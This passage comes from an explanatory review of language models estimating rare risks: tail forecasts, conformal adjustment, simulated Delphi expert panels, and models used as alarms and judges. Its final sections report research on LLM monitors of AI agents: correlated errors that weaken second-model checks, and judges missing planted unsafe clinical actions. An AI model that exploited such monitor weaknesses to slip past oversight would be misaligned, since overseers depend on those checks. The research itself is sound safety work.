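The measles data are fairer, because they include every pre-vaccine season in every state that had enough records and a peak of at least 50 cases. The models received the first 12 weeks of data from each season. More capable models forecast the first few weeks better, but the correlation between capability and accuracy reached zero by about 8 weeks ahead and was negative from 12 weeks on. This result is less secure than it might seem from the number of seasons, because the correlation is across only 28 models. Removing the three Mistral models weakened the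 correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20.

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent series and +0.22 on historical epidemics, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted this because influenza doesn't overshoot its early trend as sharply as measles can. The historical test is weak support because it included only seven models.

### Why Brier scores hide the error

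The error was concentrated in the models' 90th-percentile forecasts. For the four quantities in the game that could collapse, the correlation between models' capability and the accuracy of their 90th-percentile forecasts fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. The correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models projected the growth further and raised the top of their range, but did not lower the bottom to allow for a collapse.

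A Brier score for a single threshold can miss an extreme forecast completely. Suppose two models forecast measles cases and both give a median of 300, but one gives a 90th percentile of 1,000 and the other gives 100,000. The actual number is 200. Both models imply a 50% probability of more than 300 cases, so both have a Brier score of 0.25 for that threshold. The pinball loss for the 90th percentile is 80 for the first model and 9,980 for the second.

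The same thing happened in the study. When the researchers converted the game forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a typical value, the correlation between capability and the Brier score was +0.50. The correlation between capability and CRPS on the same forecasts was −0.51. For measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their poor CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, which few outcomes reached.

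The models' upper estimates were often too low. On average across the models, 61% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile for the collapsible quantities in the game at turn 270, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks, instead of 90%. More capable models came closer to 90% on both tests, but their average error was larger because some of their forecasts were far too high. Several had a mean CRPS above 100,000 on measles, whereas Mistral's older models scored around 400.

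Which model is better therefore depends on the decision. The more capable models did better on threshold questions, such as whether a hospital's cases will exceed its number of beds. But if the hospital bought beds in proportion to the model's upper estimate, one absurdly high forecast could cost more than many good forecasts saved.

The consequences also depend on whether high or low values are dangerous. An inflated upper tail is a false alarm in an epidemic, but in a housing boom it means the model overestimates the chance that prices will keep rising and misses the crash. A lender would care most about the lower tail, which was also unreliable. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest horizons were below the stated 10th percentile. If a lender's forecasts were that poor, losses forecast to have a 1 in 10 chance would happen about half the time.

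### Would the same thing happen in normal use?

People usually say what the numbers represent when they ask for a forecast. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the start date of its COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The models had probably learned about the pandemic in training, so the improvement may come from remembering how it went.

In a more informative test, the prompt described the measles series only as data on a communicable disease. The correlation improved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. The effect is therefore likely to be weaker in practice than the headline results suggest, at least for epidemics.

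Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers to direct questions about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its forecast still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model can evidently mention the right risk in its explanation without accounting for it in its numbers, so users need to check both.

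Another objection is that the models did little or no reasoning before answering in the tests on epidemics, house prices and inflation. In the game, 11 of the 28 models reasoned by default. Among those 11, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, stronger than the −0.42 for all 28, but it was not statistically significant with so few models. The researchers also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with more reasoning, which changed their errors at 16 and 20 weeks by less than 5%. Lack of reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the researchers did not rerun all the models.

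The study also can't show how models judge very rare outcomes. A 90th percentile is a level with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded. A model that puts it at 2,000 cases might put the 1-in-1,000 level at 3,000 or 300,000, and you can't tell which from the five numbers.

### Newer models and other quantities

The closest test of newer models is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Freeciv and the same five percentiles. Its 11 main models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with reasoning switched on. More capable models forecast quantities better in all three settings, with rank correlations of +0.67 to +0.92.

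That could mean newer models have overcome the problem, but the scoring also changed. Li and colleagues score treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast 1,000 times too high counts as only three times as bad as one 10 times too high. They also limit how much a single game can lower a model's score. Both choices are reasonable for comparing general skill, but they obscure the kind of huge overshoots that caused the earlier result. Rescoring the same forecasts on the original scale would show whether newer models still overshoot this badly.

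Averaging can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports that three language models beat three specialised time-series models on the geometric mean of CRPS. If a model's errors on four forecasts are 1, 1, 1 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is about 251 and the geometric mean is about 5.6. The ordinary mean and the worst cases are more useful to a risk manager for whom the fourth error would be ruinous.

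*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about real quantities, such as a year's shortfall in silver supply and the death toll of an air crash. The models could search a collection of news articles, and were asked to answer each question with a range that had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Coverage, the share of true values that fell inside the ranges, was 79.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for the worst.

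Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but the largest quantities were the hardest to estimate. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. In a separate test of three models, coverage fell further short of the target when the researchers asked for 95% ranges. These weaknesses matter because disaster planning often depends on large quantities and high-confidence ranges.

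In finance, *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) used language models to write economic crisis scenarios, then converted them into investment losses with a fixed procedure. The paper concludes that the method "shifts the mean, not the tail", meaning that it made typical losses worse but added little at the extreme end. The paper compares these losses with resampled past returns, so it does not test whether the models can predict real losses.

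Some models trained specifically on time series avoid poor tail forecasts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often outcomes fell below the forecast 1st percentile. For two of the four models, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, the frequency differed from the expected 1% by more than 10 percentage points. For Moirai and Chronos-2, the errors shrank towards the tails. An organisation with a long record of measurements should therefore compare a language model with a specialised one at the percentile it plans to use.

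### How often do 99% ranges contain the truth?

FermiEval tests ranges at higher confidence levels. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,000 estimation problems written for a student science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges with a 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% chance of containing the answer.

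On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. A user who asked this model for a "1-in-100" worst case would have got about as much protection as from a "1-in-10" one.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model gives each answer as if looking through a tunnel, using only part of the distribution it could infer from its knowledge. If that part is 65% of the distribution, a 99% range within it covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64% of the whole, and a 90% range covers about 59%. Coverage can't exceed 65%, whatever confidence level the user requests.

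This fits the flat results fairly well, but so does the simpler explanation that the models write similar ranges whatever percentage the prompt contains. If the tunnel theory is right, the tunnel's position varies from one answer to the next, so asking the same question many times and combining the extremes of the ranges would recover the missing tails. The researchers prove this mathematically under their assumptions.

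Calculating ranges from the model's next-word probabilities worked better than asking the model for a range. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of true values that fell within the 99% ranges from 64% to 90%. The ranges still missed 10% of true values, ten times the intended 1%.

### Widening the ranges with conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment uses a forecaster's past errors to widen its ranges. It takes four steps:

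1. Collect past questions with known answers, along with the model's range for each.
2. Measure how far each answer was outside its range. If it was inside, record its distance from the nearest end as a negative number.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest. With n past questions and a target of 99%, take the number in position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount.

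Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 questions for this, which makes the position the 496th. If the 496th number were 4 powers of ten, a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ would widen to 10⁻¹ to 10⁹. That range might well contain the answer, but it would be useless for most decisions.

The method brought coverage close to the target for all three models and cut their average Winkler score by 59% for 99% ranges. This score, where lower is better, adds the width of a range to a penalty for any miss. For a 99% range, the penalty is 200 times the distance from the answer to the range. The average score fell because the wider ranges reduced the penalties by more than they added in width.

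Conformal adjustment needs a lot of data for very rare events. A 99% range requires at least 99 past cases, a 99.9% range at least 999, and a 99.99% range at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide range would have guaranteed coverage.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely. The next case must therefore be no more likely than any past one to produce the worst error. That is plausible for questions drawn at random from the same competition, but it fails when the process that generates the outcomes changes. If a lender adjusted its house-price ranges using the model's errors from years of steady growth, the ranges might be far too narrow in a crash.

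*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) examined inflation forecasts from simple statistical methods and found signs of a brief but severe loss of calibration during the pandemic shock. Tests that pooled the whole period could miss it, because the many ordinary months outweighed the few extreme ones.

The same thing can happen even if the guarantee holds, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all cases. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 weekly forecasts of its losses, and 10 of those weeks fall in a financial crisis. Its 99% ranges could contain the outcome in every ordinary week, miss it in all 10 crisis weeks and still have the promised coverage. The bank could detect this by calculating coverage for the crisis weeks alone, but 10 weeks from one crisis would be weak evidence about the next.

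## Can models estimate risks that have no track record?

Many probabilities in a risk assessment, such as the chance that a stuck gauge leads to an explosion, must be estimated without past cases. Analysts do this with a risk model, which breaks an accident into smaller events and gives each one a probability. Some of those probabilities come from records, and the rest come from specialists through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the specialists.

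Estimates of risks that have no track record are harder to check than forecasts. Researchers can eventually compare an election forecast with the result, but they never observe the chance that a certain kind of attacker would break into a certain kind of network.

### How experts supply the missing numbers

The RAND Corporation developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without consulting the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. The group repeats this until the estimates settle.

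Unlike Delphi, Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, measures how good each expert is at the task. It tests them with questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. With 20 questions, a calibrated expert should have about 1 true value below the 5th percentile, 9 between the 5th and the 50th, 9 between the 50th and the 95th, and 1 above the 95th. An expert whose counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6 is giving ranges that are far too narrow, and a calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries. The method multiplies a score for calibration by a score for how informative the ranges are, and uses the product to weight the expert's answers to the real questions, so badly calibrated experts get little or no weight.

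Expert elicitation is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz write that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. Few organisations can afford a study on that scale, and even fewer can reconvene the panel when the evidence changes.

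### How a simulated panel works

Scalable Delphi follows the same procedure with a language model in every role:

1. The analyst describes the quantity to estimate and supplies the evidence.
2. The model answers as five different experts, or personas. For cybersecurity these are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
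3. The model then acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each persona reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
5. The software combines the final estimates. It uses the mean for ordinary quantities and the median for skewed ones. Where the personas give percentiles, it pools their distributions with equal weights.

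Equal weighting leaves out the part of Cooke's method that tests the experts. But LLM panels are much cheaper to run. One GPT-5.1 panel answered a full set of ransomware questions in 11 minutes for about $11.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz argue that nobody can prove such estimates right, but that a reliable estimator has to be accurate on similar quantities that people can measure, and has to improve when it gets relevant evidence.

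For the first test, the researchers used three benchmarks of how well AI agents perform security tasks. BountyBench covers real software flaws that earned their finders a reward, Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and CyberGym requires agents to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The researchers hid one agent's success rate, showed the model the other agents' rates and asked it to estimate the missing one. The five personas answered once, with no mediator or second round, so the test covers the model's estimates and not the full Delphi procedure.

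These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which newer models have since overtaken:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates | Average error, percentage points | ECE, percentage points | Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 20.0 |
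| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 16.7 |

The models clearly beat simple guessing. On BountyBench and Cybench, their expected calibration error (ECE) was no larger than a perfectly calibrated panel would get by chance. On CyberGym, which has far more tasks, their miscalibration was small but real. Some of the correlation on BountyBench arose because agents fix flaws much more often than they find them, a difference that is easy to predict. Within each type of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

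Without the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation here, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement.

Lorenz and Fritz see this as a strength of the method, because the estimates responded to evidence. It also suggests that the models did well largely by comparing a familiar product with similar ones. For example, one persona estimated about 30% for GPT-4o, reasoning that it must be weaker than a Claude model that scored 38% and stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. The recorded rate was 12.5%. An analyst estimating the chance that operators will ignore an alarm seldom has measured rates for 19 similar cases.

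Memory doesn't explain the results, because when the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without showing any others, errors averaged 13 to 19 points.

### Agreement with three human panels

The next comparison was with human experts. In a study published in March 2025, Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI and four co-authors had asked two panels of experts how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with help from AI of various abilities. The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points, and those from Opus 4.1's panel differed by 12.8.

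The second set of human estimates came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in which nine experts estimated ten quantities for ransomware attacks on small companies. Fritz also co-authored that paper, so the two projects are not fully independent. The simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The briefing gave 10 as the number of criminal groups without AI. For the number with the most capable AI, the median estimate was 30 from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. Both models gave similar reasons, such as pressure from law enforcement, so an analyst could not have used the reasons to decide which number to believe.

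One question was worded ambiguously. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who do is $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of the average among victims who pay, and the human panel answered that question. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started instead from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, the average over all victims. This was a defensible reading of the wording. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

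The discussion stage made Opus 4.1's results worse. The one persona that had read the question as intended saw from the mediator's summary that it was an outlier, and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Opus 4.1's written reasons didn't mention the $165,000 starting point, but the researchers found it in the reasoning traces the model produces before answering. They noticed the gap because they also had human answers to compare with. An organisation that used a simulated panel because it couldn't afford a human one wouldn't have those answers to alert it to the problem.

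The third comparison used a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels had a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Lorenz and Fritz then added observations from after 2018 to the briefing and ran GPT-5.1's panel again. The new data showed almost no ice loss beyond the earlier trend, and the medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lowering the estimates was sensible given this evidence, but it is unclear whether they should have fallen so far, because the observations covered only a few years and their margins of error were larger than the changes they measured. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim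 that the size of the drop is right.

### Do these results apply to rare events?

The benchmark test included very few small probabilities. Of the 73 success rates that the models estimated, 68 were 1.7% or higher, one was 0.1%, and four were zeros from 40 tasks each. By the rule of three, no successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. An average error of 5 percentage points is good when the true rate is 40%, but far too large for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

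The stated uncertainty was also unreliable. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals, but a risk analyst needs some measure of uncertainty and could easily make that mistake.

Agreement among the personas isn't much reassurance either. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the first gap fell to 0.5 points, but the second fell only to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Discussion makes them agree without adding any knowledge the model lacked. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round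 spread and from disagreement between different models.

Agreement with human experts is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a model's estimates are accurate. The two human panels in the malware study disagreed by more than 16 points, so they can't both have been right. Language models also learn from the reports that experts write and read, so they could share the experts' mistakes.

Lorenz and Fritz reply that these limits apply to every kind of elicitation. If a quantity has no observable true value, nobody can check a human panel's estimate of it either, and risk managers have relied on human panels for decades. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof from models but not from people, though it doesn't make the two equally trustworthy. Human panels usually include people with different training and experience, and Cooke's method tests each of them on questions from the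 relevant field.

The same kind of test would suit models well. Plant operators have long records of how often pumps, valves and switches fail, and some of these failures happen about once in 1,000 uses. A simulated panel could answer hundreds of questions about these failures for a modest sum. Good results would be much more relevant to estimating the risk of an explosion than benchmark scores, though they wouldn't prove that the panel's estimate was right.

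### How small errors multiply

Errors that look minor in a test can become serious inside a risk model. Suppose about once a year a depot's gauge sticks during a delivery, and the tank will overflow unless the backup switch works. An explosion then requires three things to go wrong. A fault tree joins them with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened.

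| Event | True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The backup switch fails | 10% | 3.3% |
| Nobody notices the overflow in time | 10% | 3.3% |
| The vapour ignites | 10% | 3.3% |
| All three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

Each estimate is a third of the true value, so their product is 1/27 of the true value. If the accident would cost $1 billion, its expected cost would appear to be about $37,000 a year instead of $1 million, and the depot would wrongly reject a $400,000 safeguard. Yet each estimate is off by less than 7 percentage points, only slightly more than the models' average error on BountyBench.

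The combined error depends on whether the individual errors go in the same direction. If each of the three estimates were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel in three cases out of four, leaving only a threefold error. A single model that underestimates equipment failures, human errors and ignition for the same reason will produce the 27-fold error every time. Using different models for different branches might reduce this risk, though models that learned from similar text could still err in the same direction. OR gates compound errors less because they roughly add small probabilities, so if every branch is three times too low, the total is also three times too low.

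### Cyber risk models filled in by simulated experts

Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing and the sabotage of infrastructure, to estimate how much AI would increase the yearly damage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

Filling in such a model takes a lot of expert time. For the ransomware scenario, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes giving the experts calibration exercises and having experienced forecasters question their reasoning, help that a simulated panel doesn't get. For the other eight scenarios,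 five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

Both panels completed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Three of the four terms in the risk model are quantities, and halving all three would reduce the total to one-eighth. In the full model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

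Both groups made errors, so the human estimates weren't necessarily right. One human expert gave a figure only a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts made logical errors, sometimes estimating less risk from a more capable AI even though the prompt specified that it could do everything the weaker one could.

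The simulated panel's distributions also had thinner tails. The human experts became more uncertain about extreme losses as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. Narrow ranges can make a growing risk appear to shrink. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6. Suppose an attack without AI could cause anywhere from almost no damage to $20 million in damage, with $1 million most likely. The average is about $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.5 million for an attack with AI but gives a maximum of only $3 million, the average falls to about $1.5 million. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk, which the researchers attribute partly to such narrow ranges.

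They advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest modelling extreme losses separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but notes a bias towards well-documented situations, inconsistency between models and the difficulty of checking results without known answers. The bias would be especially damaging here, because analysts turn to elicitation when documentation is scarce.

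### Language models in nuclear risk assessment

The nuclear industry has the most experience estimating probabilities for accidents that have hardly ever happened. Researchers there have mostly used language models for narrower tasks than estimating those probabilities.

Several projects use language models to work out the structure of a risk model or to prepare the data that go into it. Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026), in *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, had a language model read the documentation of a reactor's emergency cooling system and identify which functions depend on which components. They measured how completely and consistently it reproduced the structure. Zhang, Sohag and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model*, extracted causes from failure reports at US plants, and *A knowledge-informed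 large language model framework* sorts plant records to find events that could start an accident during a shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory is developing a tool to write the computer code for whole risk models, according to Ma, in *A Comparative Study of PRA Methodologies for Light-Water and Advanced Reactors*. This work could save analysts a great deal of time and give them better data on component failures, but success at these tasks is not evidence that a language model can estimate the chance of a meltdown.

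Human reliability analysis comes closer to the problem. It estimates the probability that operators will make a mistake, such as failing to diagnose a leak in time. In *KRAIL*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a task in the standard terms of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission database. After an expert reviews the description, software looks up the matching error rate. In tests on 96 cases, when the prompt included five worked examples, the model's five best suggestions included the factor that most affected the operators' performance in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of factor.

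That standard is generous, because the choice among the five can greatly change the probability. In the database, operators have a 0.16% chance of dismissing critical information if they have no misleading expectation and a 25% chance if they do, which is more than 150 times as high. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the final probabilities. Even correctly looked-up probabilities would not be observed frequencies, since the database lists both of these figures as expert judgement.

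Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures, then to carry out a complete human reliability analysis. Two specialists in the method reviewed the result. The model's analysis showed considerable knowledge of nuclear plants and described realistic alarms and procedures, but it skipped required steps, mixed in terms from other methods and split up actions that analysts normally treat together. It also drew conclusions about the "dominant" failures without calculating any error probabilities, so the reviewers had no numbers to assess.

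Language models can also play the operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses several models to simulate a control-room crew and study how a team fails, for example when junior members don't challenge a supervisor's wrong diagnosis. This could help analysts notice ways a crew might fail that they hadn't considered. Before using the simulated failure rate as a probability, analysts would have to show that simulated crews fail about as often as real ones.

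A more cautious approach is to stop the model from filling gaps. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes dividing the analysis into small steps, each with a list of permitted sources. If the plant's procedures don't support a claim, the model must mark it as unsupported and request the missing document. It can't prepare the inputs for a probability until a reviewer can see its assumptions. Hildebrandt illustrates the proposal with an example but doesn't test it. The method wouldn't make an unobserved probability easier to estimate, but it would let a reviewer see which numbers are based on evidence and which are guesses.

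## Can models recognise a rare danger as it develops?

Language models can also monitor a running system by reading sensor values, reports or case records and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. If the danger is rare, even an accurate model will raise mostly false alarms, because there are far more safe days than dangerous ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a danger is present on 1 day in 1,000. A model catches 99% of the dangerous days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the quiet ones. In 100,000 days there will be about 100 dangerous ones, of which the model catches 99, and 99,900 quiet ones, on which it raises 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of dangers caught and f the false-alarm rate:

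Share of alarms that are real = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of quiet days would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 50%. Catching every danger instead of 99% of them would hardly change that share.

In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski applies the same numbers to a model that screens each day's news reports for an unusual event, such as an emerging crisis. The 1% error rate comes from a test of how often leading models make things up when they summarise short documents, so the rate for screening news could well be different. A person can check the report behind each flag, but someone screening for 1,000 such events would have about ten false flags and one real one to check every day.

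### When does a second check help?

One remedy is to have a second model check every alarm. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. The table adds a second, equally accurate model to the example above.

| Second check | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Errors independent of the first model's | 98 | 10 | 91% |
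| Wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 99 | 999 | 9% |

Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

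Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that number above 2.6. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

That excuse is weaker for questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so upgrading both models doesn't necessarily make the second check more independent.

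Choosing a reviewer from another developer may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that pairing a review by the model that wrote a document with one by an outside model caught 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the reviewers' ability rather than their independence. Song also could not verify that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

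A check that uses different evidence is more promising, provided it isn't counted as just one more vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote in panels of models judging computer code with the result of running the code's tests. This raised accuracy by 10 to 23 percentage points where the panel was split by a single vote, but it couldn't change the verdict in other cases. At a fuel depot, a reading from a second, independent gauge should therefore be able to confirm or overrule an alarm by itself.

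### Several readings raised together

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B) on 60 invented sets of indoor sensor readings and gave them the safety limit for each sensor. When one reading was over its limit, even by 1%, the models were almost always right, scoring 0.975 to 1.000 out of 1.

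In 20 other scenarios, several readings were high but none was over its limit. One had carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million (limit 70), carbon dioxide at 1,640 (limit 2,000), fine particles at 44 micrograms per cubic metre (limit 55) and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion (limit 1,000). The models typically listed each reading as within the safe range and concluded that the room was safe. The occupational safety formula for combined exposure divides each reading by its limit and adds the results. Here the total is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23, and anything above 1 is a concern.

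The benchmark probably overstates the failure. Its formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, which carbon monoxide and fine particles probably don't have. The formula would also raise an alarm if all four sensor readings were just over a quarter of their limits. The score for recognising that precautions were needed was so strict that no model got above 0.25 even when a single reading was over its limit. The scores for recommended actions are more informative. DeepSeek got 0.59 on the combined scenarios, so it often recommended something appropriate, but the other four models got between 0 and 0.17.

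These are older models, and Iqbal suggests that asking explicitly about combined exposure might help. Still, a model that handles single limits perfectly may miss a danger spread across several readings, so an organisation should test for this separately.

Iqbal supplied the safety limits, but a model in a plant might have to find them in safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, tested four models on ten of these sheets. The best combination, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, extracted 84% of the fields correctly. It missed 14% of the information that was there and filled in 11% of the fields that should have been empty. A missing exposure limit could prevent an alarm, and an invented one could cause a false alarm or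 hide a real danger. All four models are now well out of date, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but someone would still need to check the extracted limits before relying on them.

### Planted errors in clinical work

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether models could spot dangerous mistakes by an AI agent working with patient records. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of 162 tasks, such as checking a laboratory result and ordering a drug, in a simulated hospital record system. He then made 416 copies of these runs, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, ten times the right dose or a skipped laboratory check that was required. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

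The results depended heavily on what the judges could see. These are averages for the six judges when the prompt told them to examine each step:

| What the judges saw | Most harmful errors missed | Correct runs flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | 21% | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0% | 39% |
| Also the data the record system returned | 3% | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% |

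Judges that saw only the final answer flagged correct runs about as often as faulty ones, so they caught most of the harmful errors only because they flagged so many runs. Access to the patient's data made the biggest difference to false alarms.

The miss rates for the most harmful errors are based on only 12 cases, nine of them overdoses. When given all the information, five judges missed none of the 12, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. The sixth, MedGemma, the only one with special medical training, missed four of the nine overdoses. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts on runs with a misreported clinical value, and in nine of them the judge had noted the contradiction but still called the run safe.

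About two-thirds of the runs in the test were faulty. Ghafouri calculates that if only 1% were faulty, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 were faulty, about 3% of the warnings would be correct.

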